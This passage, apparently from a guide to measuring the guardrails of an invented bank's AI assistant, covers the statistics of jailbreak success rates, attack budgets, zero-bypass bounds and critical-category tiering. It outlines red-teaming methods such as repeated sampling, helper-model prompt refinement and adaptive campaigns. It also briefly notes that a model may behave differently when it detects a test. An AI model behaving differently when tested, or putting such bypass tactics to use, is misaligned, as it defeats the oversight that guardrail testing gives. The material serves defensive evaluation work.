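Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a study that reported success rates on a Llama 2 model of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an established one. The study generated 392 responses to each prompt for its own attack and used the best one, but generated only one response per prompt for the older attack. If each response had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time, so the comparison couldn't show which attack was better. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new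 treatment with three-year survival under an old one.

They also tested repetition without any special attack. Using prompts from another study, they sent each plain request to an older Llama model 50 times, at a setting that made its answers more varied, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best attack in that study had scored 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but anyone who claims that a sophisticated attack works should show that it beats simple repetition.

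Comparing categories is harder still. The abuse inputs may have been more or less difficult than the advice inputs, and nobody has calibrated them against each other. The bank therefore can't conclude from 7% and 4% that its advice guardrail is weaker. Chouldechova and colleagues would accept such a comparison if both sets of inputs came from real use, because the rates would then describe what happens in each category. The bank has no such traffic before launch.

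Using identical procedures doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a public test may have become contaminated between uses. A fair comparison may also require different procedures. For example, English and Spanish tests need different wording, and perhaps different reviewers, to measure the same risk.

The bank will most often want to compare its own platform before and after a repair. Suppose the engineers adjust the advice filter and the validators rerun the same 100 inputs, five times each. Four inputs now get through, all among the original seven. If the repair had made no difference, a switch from bypass to block would be as likely as the reverse, and all three switches would go in the same direction one time in four. The test therefore provides little evidence of improvement. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting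 a fall in the bypass rate from 1% to 0.5%.

Developers' published results are often hard to compare over time. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6. In coding, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. In computer use with extended thinking, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time at one attempt and 78.6% at 200. With safeguards, the rate at 200 attempts was 57.1%. No attack had succeeded against Opus 4.5 in the same setting. The newer model may have been weaker there, or the attacker may have been stronger. Anthropic had responded to the Opus 4.5 result by saying it would develop better attacks.

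More recent models have done much better, but on a different test. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reported in August 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time at one try and 2.0% at 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These results come from a newer benchmark of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes. It replaced the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because Claude models were resisting nearly all of the older benchmark's attacks. Because the attacks and the number of tries differ, the gap between 33.6% at ten tries on the old benchmark and 2.0% at 15 on the new one doesn't measure progress. Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark for this kind of attack. That ranks it above the company's earlier models but doesn't show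 how often attacks on the bank's own platform would succeed.

### Equal budgets

Attack methods differ in how many tries they use, so a fair comparison has to give them the same number. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 published attacks this way. It sets the budget in target calls, which are the responses an attacker may draw from the model under attack. The success rate at a given budget is the share of forbidden requests for which at least one response within that budget was harmful.

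Two of the attacks swapped rank as the number of calls allowed increased. One used a second AI model to refine its prompts, and the other sent random variations of the same request. In a test of 200 forbidden requests on a small Llama model, the refining attack had the higher bypass rate at five calls, 60.5% against 43.5%. At 100 calls, the random attack had the higher rate, 96.0% against 91.5%.

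He and colleagues chose target calls partly because testers can count them on any system. The usual alternative is to estimate the computing power an attack uses, but outsiders rarely know how much a commercial model uses for each response. Real attackers also tend to run short of calls, since providers may limit or close an account after repeated suspicious requests. If the invented bank suspends customers after five suspicious messages, results at five calls describe an attacker with one account, and results at 100 calls describe one with 20.

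Counting only target calls can understate the effort an attack takes. The quickest attack in the study succeeded for 98.7% of requests on average and needed about four target calls per request, but it relied heavily on a helper model to rewrite prompts before sending them. No attack that relied on a helper model was efficient in both target calls and helper calls. He and colleagues therefore report the two kinds of call separately. The bank's validators can likewise report both the messages they sent to the platform and the hours they spent preparing them.

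The study measured harmful responses from models, mostly open ones, and used an automated judge to identify them. Its percentages do not apply to a bank's platform with its own filters and permission checks. The reversal still matters in practice, because a validator who picked the strongest attack from results at 100 calls might be using the wrong one for a test that allows five.

### Effort to first success

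The bypass rate is less useful when testers nearly always get through eventually, or when each campaign takes so long that the bank can run only a few. In those cases, validators can measure how much effort the first bypass took, in messages, hours or money. The UK AI Security Institute did this when it timed its experts on two systems. The experts bypassed both but needed far longer on the later one, an improvement that a pass-or-fail result would not have shown.

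The attack that succeeds more often can also need more calls. In He and colleagues' test on the small Llama model, the random attack succeeded for more requests at 100 calls than the refining attack did, but it needed 27.4 calls on average, against 16.2 for the refining attack. A bank worried about patient criminals would care more about the success rate, while one that closes suspicious accounts quickly would care more about the number of calls.

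Averages of this kind depend on how testers treat failures. He and colleagues count a failed request as having used the whole budget. Suppose three specialists each have 24 hours to bypass a guardrail. One succeeds after 3 hours, another after 9, and the third fails. Counting the failure as 24 hours gives an average of 12 hours. If the third specialist also failed under a 48-hour limit, the average would be 20 hours, although the guardrail would be no stronger. Leaving out the failure would give an average of 6 hours, which understates the difficulty. The median is 9 hours under either limit. With so few specialists, it is clearest to report all three results.

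Bypassing a guardrail also takes less effort once someone has found a method. A specialist may need days to develop one that another person can copy in minutes. Validators should therefore record whether each successful bypass used a new or known method, and how long they took to repeat it. For a bank, the repeat time may matter more, because criminals share methods that work.

The report should also describe the testers' experience and what they knew about the platform, because both affect how long a bypass takes.

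### Why a pooled rate misleads

Across the invented bank's five categories, 33 of 2,500 attempts bypassed the guardrails, a pooled rate of 1.3%. This rate doesn't show that one of the 33 was a payment bypass, which was more serious than the other 32. The head of digital banking might still prefer to show the committee only the pooled rate.

A pooled rate can also improve without the repair that matters most. If the engineers fixed only the abuse failures, the pooled rate would fall to 0.5%, but the assistant could still pay a bill without confirmation. Adding 2,500 plain requests that the guardrails easily block would halve the original rate without any repair. The committee should therefore see each category separately, with counts as well as percentages, because "1 in 500" is harder to overlook than "0.2%".

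Pooling attack methods causes a similar problem. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, using four families of automated attack. The models stopped nearly all attacks that only disguised a request in a fixed way, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted over several rounds. A bypass rate averaged over all the attacks would depend heavily on how many easily blocked attacks the testers included.

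Bypasses and wrong blocks should also be reported separately. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a guardrail's aim as minimising the sum of the rates of successful attacks and wrongly blocked legitimate queries. This sum is a reasonable target for developing a filter, but it treats one percentage point of either error as equally bad. The bank would accept many delayed payments to prevent one unauthorised payment, but far fewer wrong blocks to prevent an insult. It also needs to see that its guardrails had no bypasses for self-harm but wrongly blocked 11 of 100 legitimate inputs.

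### A one-page report form

Kaur proposes a 22-entry form for reporting a test that found no harmful outputs, with one form for each category and model. The shorter version below also works for tests that found bypasses. It leaves out the entries Kaur uses to weigh a result of zero, and adds the platform's configuration, the test dates and over-blocking. The right-hand column shows the invented bank's entry for investment advice.

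Validators should complete the first seven rows, except for the closing date, before testing. Otherwise they might choose the unit or the number of tries that makes the result look best. The last row should contain the strongest statement that the results support, in words that the committee can understand without reading the rest of the page.

| Entry | Investment advice, app chat |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A customer with one account asks for personal advice and does not adapt |
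| Event counted | The input filter allows a request for a personal recommendation |
| Test method | Fixed list of new inputs written by the validators |
| Unit and tries | 100 inputs, five tries each, all completed; 500 attempts |
| Configuration | Frozen release with all guardrails on; list of component versions attached |
| Dates | 9 to 13 November 2026 |
| Not covered | Uploaded files, retrieved documents, languages other than English, skilled campaigns |
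| Bypasses, with over-blocking beside them | Bypasses: 12 of 500 attempts (2.4%) and 7 of 100 inputs (7%, 95% interval 3.4% to 13.7%). Over-blocking: 9 of 100 legitimate inputs (9%, interval 4.8% to 16.2%) |
| Harmful completions | 8 of 500 attempts, each confirmed by a person |
| Effort to first success | Not measured, because no specialist attacked this category |
| Positive control | With the filters off, 64 of the 100 inputs drew a recommendation |
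| Unresolved or excluded attempts | None unresolved; three timeouts, all repeated |
| Supported claim | Customers who ask repeatedly in the English chat can sometimes get a request for investment advice past the filter |

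## What a result of zero bypasses shows

In the invented bank's fixed test, none of the 500 attempts to get another customer's data succeeded, and none of the 500 attempts in the self-harm category did either. A platform that fails occasionally would often produce the same result as one that never fails. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the attempts were independent and whether they could have found a weakness.

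### How often a weak platform passes

The formula for an attacker's repeated tries also gives the chance that a weak platform passes a test. If each of n independent attempts has a chance p of getting past the guardrails, the chance that all of them fail is:

chance of a clean result = (1 − p)^n

If a platform lets through 0.1% of forbidden requests, the bank's validators have about a 61% chance of finding no bypasses in 500 attempts. Kaur calculates a 59.4% chance at the same rate for AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. Testers would need 2,995 prompts to bring that chance below 5%. The table gives Kaur's results for other rates and sample sizes.

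| True rate | 250 attempts | 520 attempts | 2,100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A test of a few hundred prompts detects common failures well but rare ones poorly. Kaur also calculates how much a result of zero bypasses should move someone who is undecided between two bypass rates. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, zero bypasses in 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies the odds by only 1.3.

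How much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator starts out thinking two possible bypass rates are equally likely, and considers an unsafe launch 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator would need 915 prompts without a bypass to settle on a rate of 0.5% rather than 1%, and 92,097 to settle on 0.005% rather than 0.01%.

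### The upper confidence bound

Validators rarely know which true rate to assume. They can instead look for the highest rate at which a clean result would still occur 5% of the time, which is the 95% upper confidence bound. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* One of their examples, which Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) revisit in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, concerns a new contrast agent, a substance that makes scans clearer. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the bound is 3/167, or 1.8%. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of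 patients, so the new one could cause them almost 12 times as often and still be consistent with the data.

Surgeons have made the same mistake with clean records. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series.

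For the invented bank's 0 of 500, the bound is 0.6% if the attempts are independent. The textbook margin of error doesn't help here because with no bypasses it gives a range from zero to zero. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses exact bounds for this reason to test control software that vendors deliver as a sealed program. The software passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate is below a limit the customer has chosen.

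The bound means that a platform with a true rate of 0.6% or more would have failed the test at least 95% of the time. This does not make it 95% likely that the true rate is below 0.6%, because to state a probability for the rate itself, validators would also need a prior, which is a judgement about the likely rate before the test.

Winkler and colleagues favour using a prior. They assume that the new contrast agent is probably about as risky as the old one, with only a 5% chance of being more than five times as risky. After 167 patients without a reaction, they are 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%, whereas the bound without a prior is 1.8%. Their approach is reasonable for a drug with a well-studied predecessor, but the bank has no such record for its assistant, and the head of digital banking would favour an optimistic prior. Winkler and colleagues also show that priors meant to be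 neutral can give very different answers when the count is zero. The validators should therefore report the bound without a prior, and separately report any calculation that uses one.

### Five tries of one input

The bank's 500 attempts used only 100 different inputs, so they provide less information than 500 different inputs would. Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect, where m is the number of tries per input and ρ is the correlation between tries of the same input:

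design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With five tries and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 500 attempts then carry about as much information as 500/3, or 167, independent ones, and the upper bound on the bypass rate rises from 0.6% to roughly 1.8%.

This is an approximation because, as Kaur points out, the design effect corrects a variance and doesn't give a true count of trials. Kaur recommends reporting the exact bound on the original count alongside one from a statistical model of the correlation. The two extremes are easier to calculate. If the tries are independent, the bound is 0.6%. If all five tries of an input always give the same result, the bank has effectively made only 100 attempts and the bound is 3%.

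The value of 0.5 is an assumption that the clean results can't confirm. Every input produced five blocks, so there is no variation from which to estimate a correlation. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, warns that identical results across groups can make a calculated interval shrink to a single point, which doesn't mean the uncertainty is zero.

Other results suggest that a correlation of 0.5 is not too pessimistic. In the bank's abusive language category, each input got through either every time or never, which is a correlation of 1. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured how consistently language models judged the same item ten times. The correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The comparison is loose because those models were checking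 answers, not working as a bank's guardrail.

Repeated tries of one input never count for more than 1/ρ independent tries, so at a correlation of 0.5 the limit is two. At that correlation, even unlimited repeats of the bank's 100 inputs would leave a bound of about 1.5%, whereas 500 unrelated inputs sent once each would give 0.6%. The lower bound depends on the inputs being unrelated. In one of Kaur's examples, inputs come in families of 25 variations with a correlation of only 0.1, and the design effect is still 3.4.

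The platform can also make tries dependent on one another. If the invented bank's cache stores the first refusal and returns it four more times, the validators have tested the filter only once. GS and colleagues reset their simulator before every run so nothing carries over. The validators can do the same by starting a new session for each try, with an empty cache and restored test accounts, and then test the cache separately.

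Repeating inputs is still useful for finding the ones that fail occasionally. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, sent 5,694 prompts to two small models five times each, then 150 times each in a separate run. On the first model, 4,923 prompts drew no harmful response in the first run, but 790 of them (16%) drew at least one in the second. On the second model, 214 of 5,610 did (3.8%). The overall share of harmful responses hardly changed between runs, going from 7.50% to 7.54% on the first model and staying at 0.63% on the second.

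Five tries per prompt were therefore enough to estimate the average bypass rate, but not to rule out a bypass by any particular prompt. By the exact formula, if five tries of one prompt produce no bypass, the upper bound on that prompt's bypass rate is still 45%. An attacker who happened to choose one of the 790 prompts would only have had to keep sending it to get past the guardrail.

Broadwater and Broadwater also trained a program to predict, from the results of the first run, which clean prompts would fail later. The 10% of prompts it ranked as riskiest contained 25% of the hidden failures on one model and 19% on the other. A simpler method, ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed, did nearly as well. The bank's validators could use the simpler method to choose which inputs to test another hundred times.

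### Zero harmful completions

The bank's bypass counts come from logs, but a count of harmful completions may depend on a judge that misses some. Suppose the validators switch off the input filter in a rehearsal, so that requests about self-harm reach the model, and the judge flags none of 500 responses. If the attempts are independent, the 0.6% bound applies to the rate at which the judge flags responses. A judge that catches 76% of harmful responses flags them at 0.76 times the true rate, so the bound on the true rate is:

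0.6% ÷ 0.76 = 0.8%

The 76% figure comes from Broadwater and Broadwater, who compared their automated judge with one author's grading of 200 responses. Their results imply that the judge caught 73 of the 96 harmful responses. With so few examples, the true share could plausibly be from 67% to 84%, which would put the bound between 0.7% and 0.9%. If the tries are correlated at 0.5, allowing for the judge's misses raises the bound from 1.8% to about 2.4%.

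Dividing by 0.76 assumes that the judge is equally likely to miss any harmful response the platform produces. If the judge consistently misses encouragement phrased as sympathy, and the assistant fails only in that way, the judge will report zero bypasses no matter how often the assistant fails.

### From a rate to a number of customers

A bound of 0.6% can still allow many bypasses if the platform receives many hostile requests. If the bank's assistant received 10,000 requests a month for other customers' data, a rate of 0.6% would mean 60 bypasses a month, and 1.8% would mean 180. These are the highest figures compatible with the test, not forecasts.

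Even at a much lower rate of 0.01%, the bank could expect one bypass a month, and a test of 500 independent attempts would find no bypasses 95% of the time. To bring the upper bound below one expected bypass a year, or one in 120,000 attempts, the validators would need about 360,000 independent attempts with no bypasses.

The volume of hostile traffic is a guess before launch, so the validators should show the calculation for several volumes. They should count only hostile requests, since multiplying the bypass rate by all customer messages would greatly overstate the number of breaches. Bypasses are also likely to come in bursts, because a criminal who finds wording that works will use it on as many accounts as possible before the bank notices. An average of one breach a month could therefore mean no breaches for a year and then a dozen in one afternoon.

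### Counting failed campaigns

The formula (1 − p)^n also works for campaigns if n is the number of campaigns, not messages. *Cortex* uses the same unit and gives each adaptive attack a fixed budget. A second trial starts again with a different tester or a new random seed and carries nothing over from the first.

Counting messages makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose two specialists each run a campaign against the bank's disclosure guardrails, send 400 messages between them and find no bypasses. If the messages are treated as independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the bypass rate is about 0.75%. The bound rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/2), or 78%, when each campaign counts as one trial. Even if skilled attackers could break into the platform three times out of four, two campaigns would both fail about 6% of the time.

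Running more campaigns lowers the bound slowly. Ten failed campaigns give a bound of 26%, and the bank would need 59 to get below 5%. At three days each, that is 177 days of specialist work for a single category. Few banks would pay for this, so the value of a failed campaign has to come mainly from what else they know about the testers' method.

### When a failed campaign is evidence

When nobody reports a side effect, doctors have to judge whether anyone looked for it properly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining medical studies, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. The equivalent question for a bypass testing campaign is how often the same method succeeds on platforms known to be weak.

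Kaur turns this into a calculation. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against a weak platform and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against a sound one, meaning one whose risk is acceptable. After a failed campaign, the odds that the platform is weak become:

new odds = old odds × (1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)

If a bypass method succeeds 90% of the time on weak platforms and 10% of the time on sound ones, a failure divides the odds that the platform is weak by nine. A committee that had thought the platform equally likely to be weak or sound should now put the chance that it is weak at 10%. Kaur expresses this change as 3.17 bits, the base-2 logarithm of nine. If each prompt in a fixed test succeeded 0.1% of the time on a weak platform and 0.05% on a sound one, about 4,400 prompts would all have to fail to provide as much evidence.

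A failed campaign is weak evidence that a platform is sound if the method succeeds almost as often on sound platforms as on weak ones. If it succeeds 90% of the time on weak platforms and 85% of the time on sound ones, a failure multiplies the odds that the platform is weak by 0.10 ÷ 0.15, which lowers the chance only from 50% to 40%. If the two rates are equal, a failure leaves the odds unchanged. A high attack success rate in a consultant's brochure therefore doesn't show that the consultant's finding nothing would be informative. A failure is also uninformative if the method rarely works on any platform.

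Kaur chose these percentages to illustrate the formula, and a bank would have to estimate its own. It can estimate q₁ with positive controls, such as the rehearsal copies with planted faults. If specialists find the fault in nine of ten copies, the estimate is 90%, but with only ten copies the true figure could be as low as about 55%. At 55%, a failed campaign halves the odds instead of dividing them by nine. The estimate would also be too high if the planted faults were easier to find than real ones.

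The chance of success on a sound platform is harder to measure, because nobody can be sure that a given platform is sound. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q₀, which gives a cautious estimate of how much evidence a failed campaign provides. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. If the real platform does this and the weak copy does not, the controls will overstate the testers' chances of finding a fault.

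This calculation can make two failed campaigns look like strong evidence even though they leave an upper bound of 78%. The bound uses only the two results, while the odds calculation also uses the testers' record on weak platforms. Two independent failures by testers with rates of 90% and 10% would divide the odds by 81. But two specialists who trained together and use the same tools may miss the same flaw, in which case the second campaign adds little. The bank should hire people with different backgrounds, and the report should give the positive control results beside the number of campaigns.

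### What a larger sample cannot repair

These bounds apply only to inputs like the ones the validators tested. Suppose the bank's platform always reveals a balance to anyone who once shared an address with the account holder, such as a former partner who has moved out. None of the 100 inputs involves such a pair, so the test finds no bypasses. A hundred thousand more attempts of the same kind would lower the bound to 0.003% without revealing the flaw.

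Kaur makes the general argument by comparing how likely each input is in the test with how likely it is in real use. A platform might fail only on a group of inputs that hardly ever appears in the test but makes up nearly all of real use. The failure rate in the test can then be arbitrarily close to zero while the real rate is close to 100%. Running more attempts does not rule this out without an assumption about how the test inputs relate to those in real use.

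Test inputs differ measurably from real ones. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots, using a score based on shared words and phrases. The test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real messages. A second method, which compares meanings, gave almost the same result. However, the real messages came mostly from ordinary users, and attack prompts ought to differ from their messages. Nobody has published a large collection of real attacks, which would allow the more relevant comparison.

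Even a perfect sample of last year's attacks would have limited value, because attackers choose what to send next. The rate of side effects in a drug trial is a fair guide to the rate in similar patients because patients don't search for the dose that will harm them. But a criminal who finds one input that works will abandon the 99 that don't, and after that their success rate may be close to 100%. The bank's bypass rate therefore depends on how the inputs are chosen, and it can change overnight even if the platform doesn't.

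The validators' own list is also weak because they wrote the inputs instead of sampling them at random. Strictly, the 0.6% bound applies to a hypothetical population of inputs from which their 100 would be a random sample. On the bank's report form, the supported claim for the disclosure category might read: "For English chat requests like those on our list, from a customer who does not adapt, the results are compatible with a bypass rate of up to about 2%." The form should not describe the category as secure.

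### Recent work on rigorous bounds

Researchers have recently tried to replace informal safety claims with mathematical guarantees. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for guardrails that consist of a general-purpose language model with written instructions. Given a limit on the share of attacks the guardrail may miss, the method searches for instructions that meet the limit while blocking as few legitimate inputs as possible. It tests each candidate on examples not used to write it, and accepts the candidate only if the exact upper bound on its miss rate is within the limit.

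The method corrects for an error that any bank could make when choosing a configuration. Suppose engineers test 20 filter settings, each with a true bypass rate of 0.6%, using 500 independent attempts per setting. Each setting has a 5% chance of showing zero bypasses, so the chance that at least one does is 64%. If the engineers report only that setting, the 0.6% upper bound on its bypass rate is misleading. Jawad and colleagues propose two procedures, one of which divides the permitted error among all the candidates. For 20 settings, this raises the bound for a result of zero bypasses from 0.6% to 1.2%.

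In experiments by Jawad and colleagues, every set of instructions that the procedures certified stayed within the miss-rate limit in a separate test. But the strictest limit they tried was 10%, at 90% confidence, which is far too loose for a critical category. The guarantee also assumes that future attacks come independently from the same source as the test examples, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt, and a change in the mix of attacks or in the model can invalidate it. When attackers could make up to 100 tries per example, one set of strictly certified instructions missed no more than 7% of attacks, while the miss rates of two sets chosen for average performance reached 80%. Jawad and colleagues treat this result as encouraging but outside the guarantee.

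*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and proves that harm is possible. A language model builds a response one piece at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. The paper's program explores the partial responses most likely to turn harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds. The true chance of harm can't be lower than this total, because any responses left unexplored could only add to it.

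In one experiment on a small Llama model, ordinary sampling found no harmful responses to a forbidden request, and the exact upper bounds on the chance of harm were between 3.8% and 5.2%. With the same computing budget, a new method proved that the chance was above zero at every setting. The highest of its lower bounds was about one in 1.7 million. This refutes a claim that harm is impossible, but it gives no upper limit on the risk. The method also needs the model's internal calculations, which a bank usually can't see if it buys access from a supplier. It needs a dependable way to recognise harm as well, and this experiment counted a response as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms.

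Nazeri and colleagues' result covers one fixed prompt. *BEAVER* (2025) extends this kind of check to many prompts by drawing 300 at random from a stated source and testing whether each is risky for a given model. An exact interval gives a lower limit on the share of risky prompts in the whole source. For prompts that tested whether models write secure code, that limit was at least 27% for every model. These results generalize to the whole source because the prompts were drawn at random. The bank can't generalize to future attacks in the same way, because it has no source that contains the inputs attackers will invent.

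## Which guardrail categories are critical

The invented bank could accept a 2% success rate for attempts to provoke an insult from its assistant, but not for attempts to make an unconfirmed payment. An organisation can decide which categories are critical by considering how severe the harm from one failure would be, whether anyone could reverse that harm, whether the failure would be illegal, how many people it would affect, and whether a later control would stop it.

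### Applying the criteria

A category is a candidate if one failure is likely to cause severe harm to one person or lesser harm to a great many. Encouragement of self-harm qualifies because a customer might die. A faulty cache that showed thousands of customers each other's statements would qualify even if most were only worried by it. A candidate is critical unless the bank can reliably stop the harm after the guardrail fails, or reverse it before it does lasting damage.

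A later control counts only if it works separately from the guardrail and the validators have tested it. The fictional bank's fraud system holds some suspicious payments, but its designers built it to detect the use of stolen cards, so it may not flag an unconfirmed payment to the customer's usual electricity company.

Illegality usually indicates severe harm, but not always. If the assistant failed to tell a customer in the EU that they were talking to a machine, the bank might break the law without hurting anyone. By contrast, a payment to someone under sanctions can be an offence however small the sum. If the law leaves no room for tolerance, the bank should treat the category as critical regardless of the other criteria.

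Article 7 of the EU's AI Act contains similar criteria for adding uses of AI to the high-risk list. The criteria, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, include the intensity of the harm, the number of people it could reach, how vulnerable they are and whether they can opt out. Damage to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible, according to *Article 7 amendments to annex iii*, another copy of the text. Claims for damages also don't count towards the redress the law already offers. A bank could sensibly adopt both rules, since a refund doesn't undo an eviction.

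| Category | Likely harm from one failure | Can the bank reverse it? | Later control | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer's data | Fraud or stalking, possibly of many people | No | None once the text is on the screen | Yes |
| Payments without confirmation | Lost savings or missed rent | Sometimes, but perhaps too late | Fraud system, which stops only some | Yes |
| Encouragement of self-harm | Death | No | None | Yes |
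| Unlicensed investment advice | A poor choice, rarely ruin | Often, if the customer has not yet acted | The customer must buy the fund separately | No |
| Abusive language | Distress | Mostly, with an apology | None | No |

### Sensitive, frequent and embarrassing failures

Some categories don't meet the criteria even though they feel critical. The assistant should handle bereavement gently, for example, but a clumsy sentence about a dead husband rarely does lasting harm.

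How often a guardrail fails is also a poor guide to whether its category is critical. In the bank's fixed test, abusive language got through 20 times as often as an unconfirmed payment. That may justify a limit on the rate of abusive language, but an unconfirmed payment is still worse because it can empty a customer's account.

Serious harm to the bank can be a reason to block approval. For example, a flaw that let one message stop all payments would harm the bank and every customer who needed to pay someone that day. Embarrassment alone, such as a newspaper printing a screenshot of the assistant praising a rival bank, is not a reason to block approval.

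### Critical, major and minor defects

Factories have sorted defects by seriousness for decades. In acceptance sampling, inspectors check some items from a batch to decide whether to accept the whole batch. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963) defines a critical defect as one that "judgment and experience indicate is likely to result in hazardous or unsafe conditions" for people who use, maintain or depend on the product. A defect that would probably stop a ship, aircraft or other major item from doing its job is also critical. A major defect is likely to cause failure or make the product much less usable, while a minor defect is unlikely to do either.

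For ordinary defects, the buyer's side sets an acceptable quality level (AQL), the highest average percentage of defective items it considers satisfactory. An AQL does not entitle the supplier to knowingly ship a defective item. The invented bank is more lenient, because its committee can approve a platform with a known weakness in a non-critical category.

The 1963 standard allows the buyer to inspect every unit for critical defects and reject the lot as soon as one is found, but doesn't require the buyer to do either. Under *MIL-DTL-51400A(EA)*, a US military product specification, inspectors must check every item for critical characteristics, and the lot is rejected if any item fails.

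The word "likely" in the 1963 definition is useful to a bank. Almost any failure could end in disaster with enough bad luck, so a bank would have to call everything critical if possibility were enough, and almost nothing if certainty were required. The next edition, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), changed "is likely to result" to "would result", which is closer to certainty. The older wording suits guardrails better, because few bypasses are certain to hurt anyone.

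GD-OTS's *SQAR 39* (2021), a set of inspection rules from an ordnance manufacturer, includes a sampling plan that rejects a whole lot for a single major or minor defect, the same limit of zero that applies to critical defects. Inspectors check every item for critical defects but only a sample for the others, with an AQL of 1.0 for major defects and 4.0 for minor ones. A small sample lets many faulty lots through, and bypass tests have the same problem, so a limit of zero means little in a critical guardrail category unless the validators also test that category much more thoroughly.

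The Department of Defense cancelled the old standard, and Quality Magazine reports that a 2008 notice referred buyers to a civilian equivalent or to *MIL-STD-1916*. *MIL-STD-1916* relies less on inspection. For each critical characteristic, the manufacturer must use either a fail-safe process or an automated check, then take samples to verify that the check works. The invented bank's payments fit this pattern because the permission check examines every payment and the validators test that check. The bank has no equally exact check for encouragement of self-harm, so it has to rely more on testing there.

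Unlike a factory, which can reject defective items and sell the rest, a bank has no sound items to set apart from a faulty AI platform, because all its customers use the same one. US rules on respirators, quoted in the forum thread *Critical characteristic on manufacturing operations test procedure*, require makers to inspect every item for critical defects and reject only the defective ones.

### Tiering by consequence, autonomy and oversight

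The OCC's framework for examiners suggests that banks may classify AI by its potential consequences, how much agency they give it and how much human oversight it has, rather than by its technical sophistication. Morrison Foerster lists other factors from the framework, including reversibility, financial impact and the scope of the system's permissions.

The framework describes two kinds of oversight that help determine whether a later control exists. A human in the loop reviews and approves an action before it happens, while a human on the loop monitors the system and can intervene. Prior approval can stop an unauthorised payment if the reviewer has time to check it properly, but monitoring may be too slow for a payment that arrives in seconds.

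The OCC's approach classifies whole uses of AI, but a zero-success rule should apply to narrower categories within each use. The fictional bank's assistant would probably rank as high-risk because it can move money. If the bank then applied the zero-success rule to everything the assistant does, a single test in which it produced an insult could block approval.

### Examples from banking, health care and general-purpose models

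In banking, both lawyers and supervisors single out AI that can take actions. PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026) reports that Alexander Boyd, an attorney at Polsinelli, urged banks to review their controls, particularly where agents can change account records or execute transactions. Changing a record can be as dangerous as making a payment, because a thief who gets the assistant to replace a customer's phone number may then receive the customer's security codes. The invented bank's assistant can't edit records, but if it could, the bank would need a fourth critical category.

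In health care, the AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that triage emergency patients. If such a system tells someone having a heart attack to wait until morning, the harm may be irreversible. Wrongly blocking a question can be just as harmful, for example if a filter rejects a question about an overdose because it mentions drugs. A zero-success rule covers only bypasses, so a hospital would need a separate limit for wrongly blocked urgent questions.

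Developers of general-purpose models have to consider harms that a bank's customers are unlikely to attempt, such as the biological misuse that the UK institute tested for at OpenAI. The AI Act also bans some practices, including some subliminal manipulation. Kang and colleagues attacked guardrails on categories drawn from the Act and treated the banned practices as the most severe. The guardrails resisted attacks better in those categories than in less strictly regulated ones, such as insurance bias and market manipulation. WildGuard, for instance, missed almost nothing in the banned categories but noticeably more in the others.

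A bank that copied a general-purpose list of guardrail categories could get its best results in the categories that matter least to its customers. On rules drawn from Instagram, the guardrails that Kang and colleagues tested had an average F1 score of 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. F1 combines the share of unsafe examples caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. Impersonation is a much greater danger to a bank than to most other businesses.

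### Hard cases

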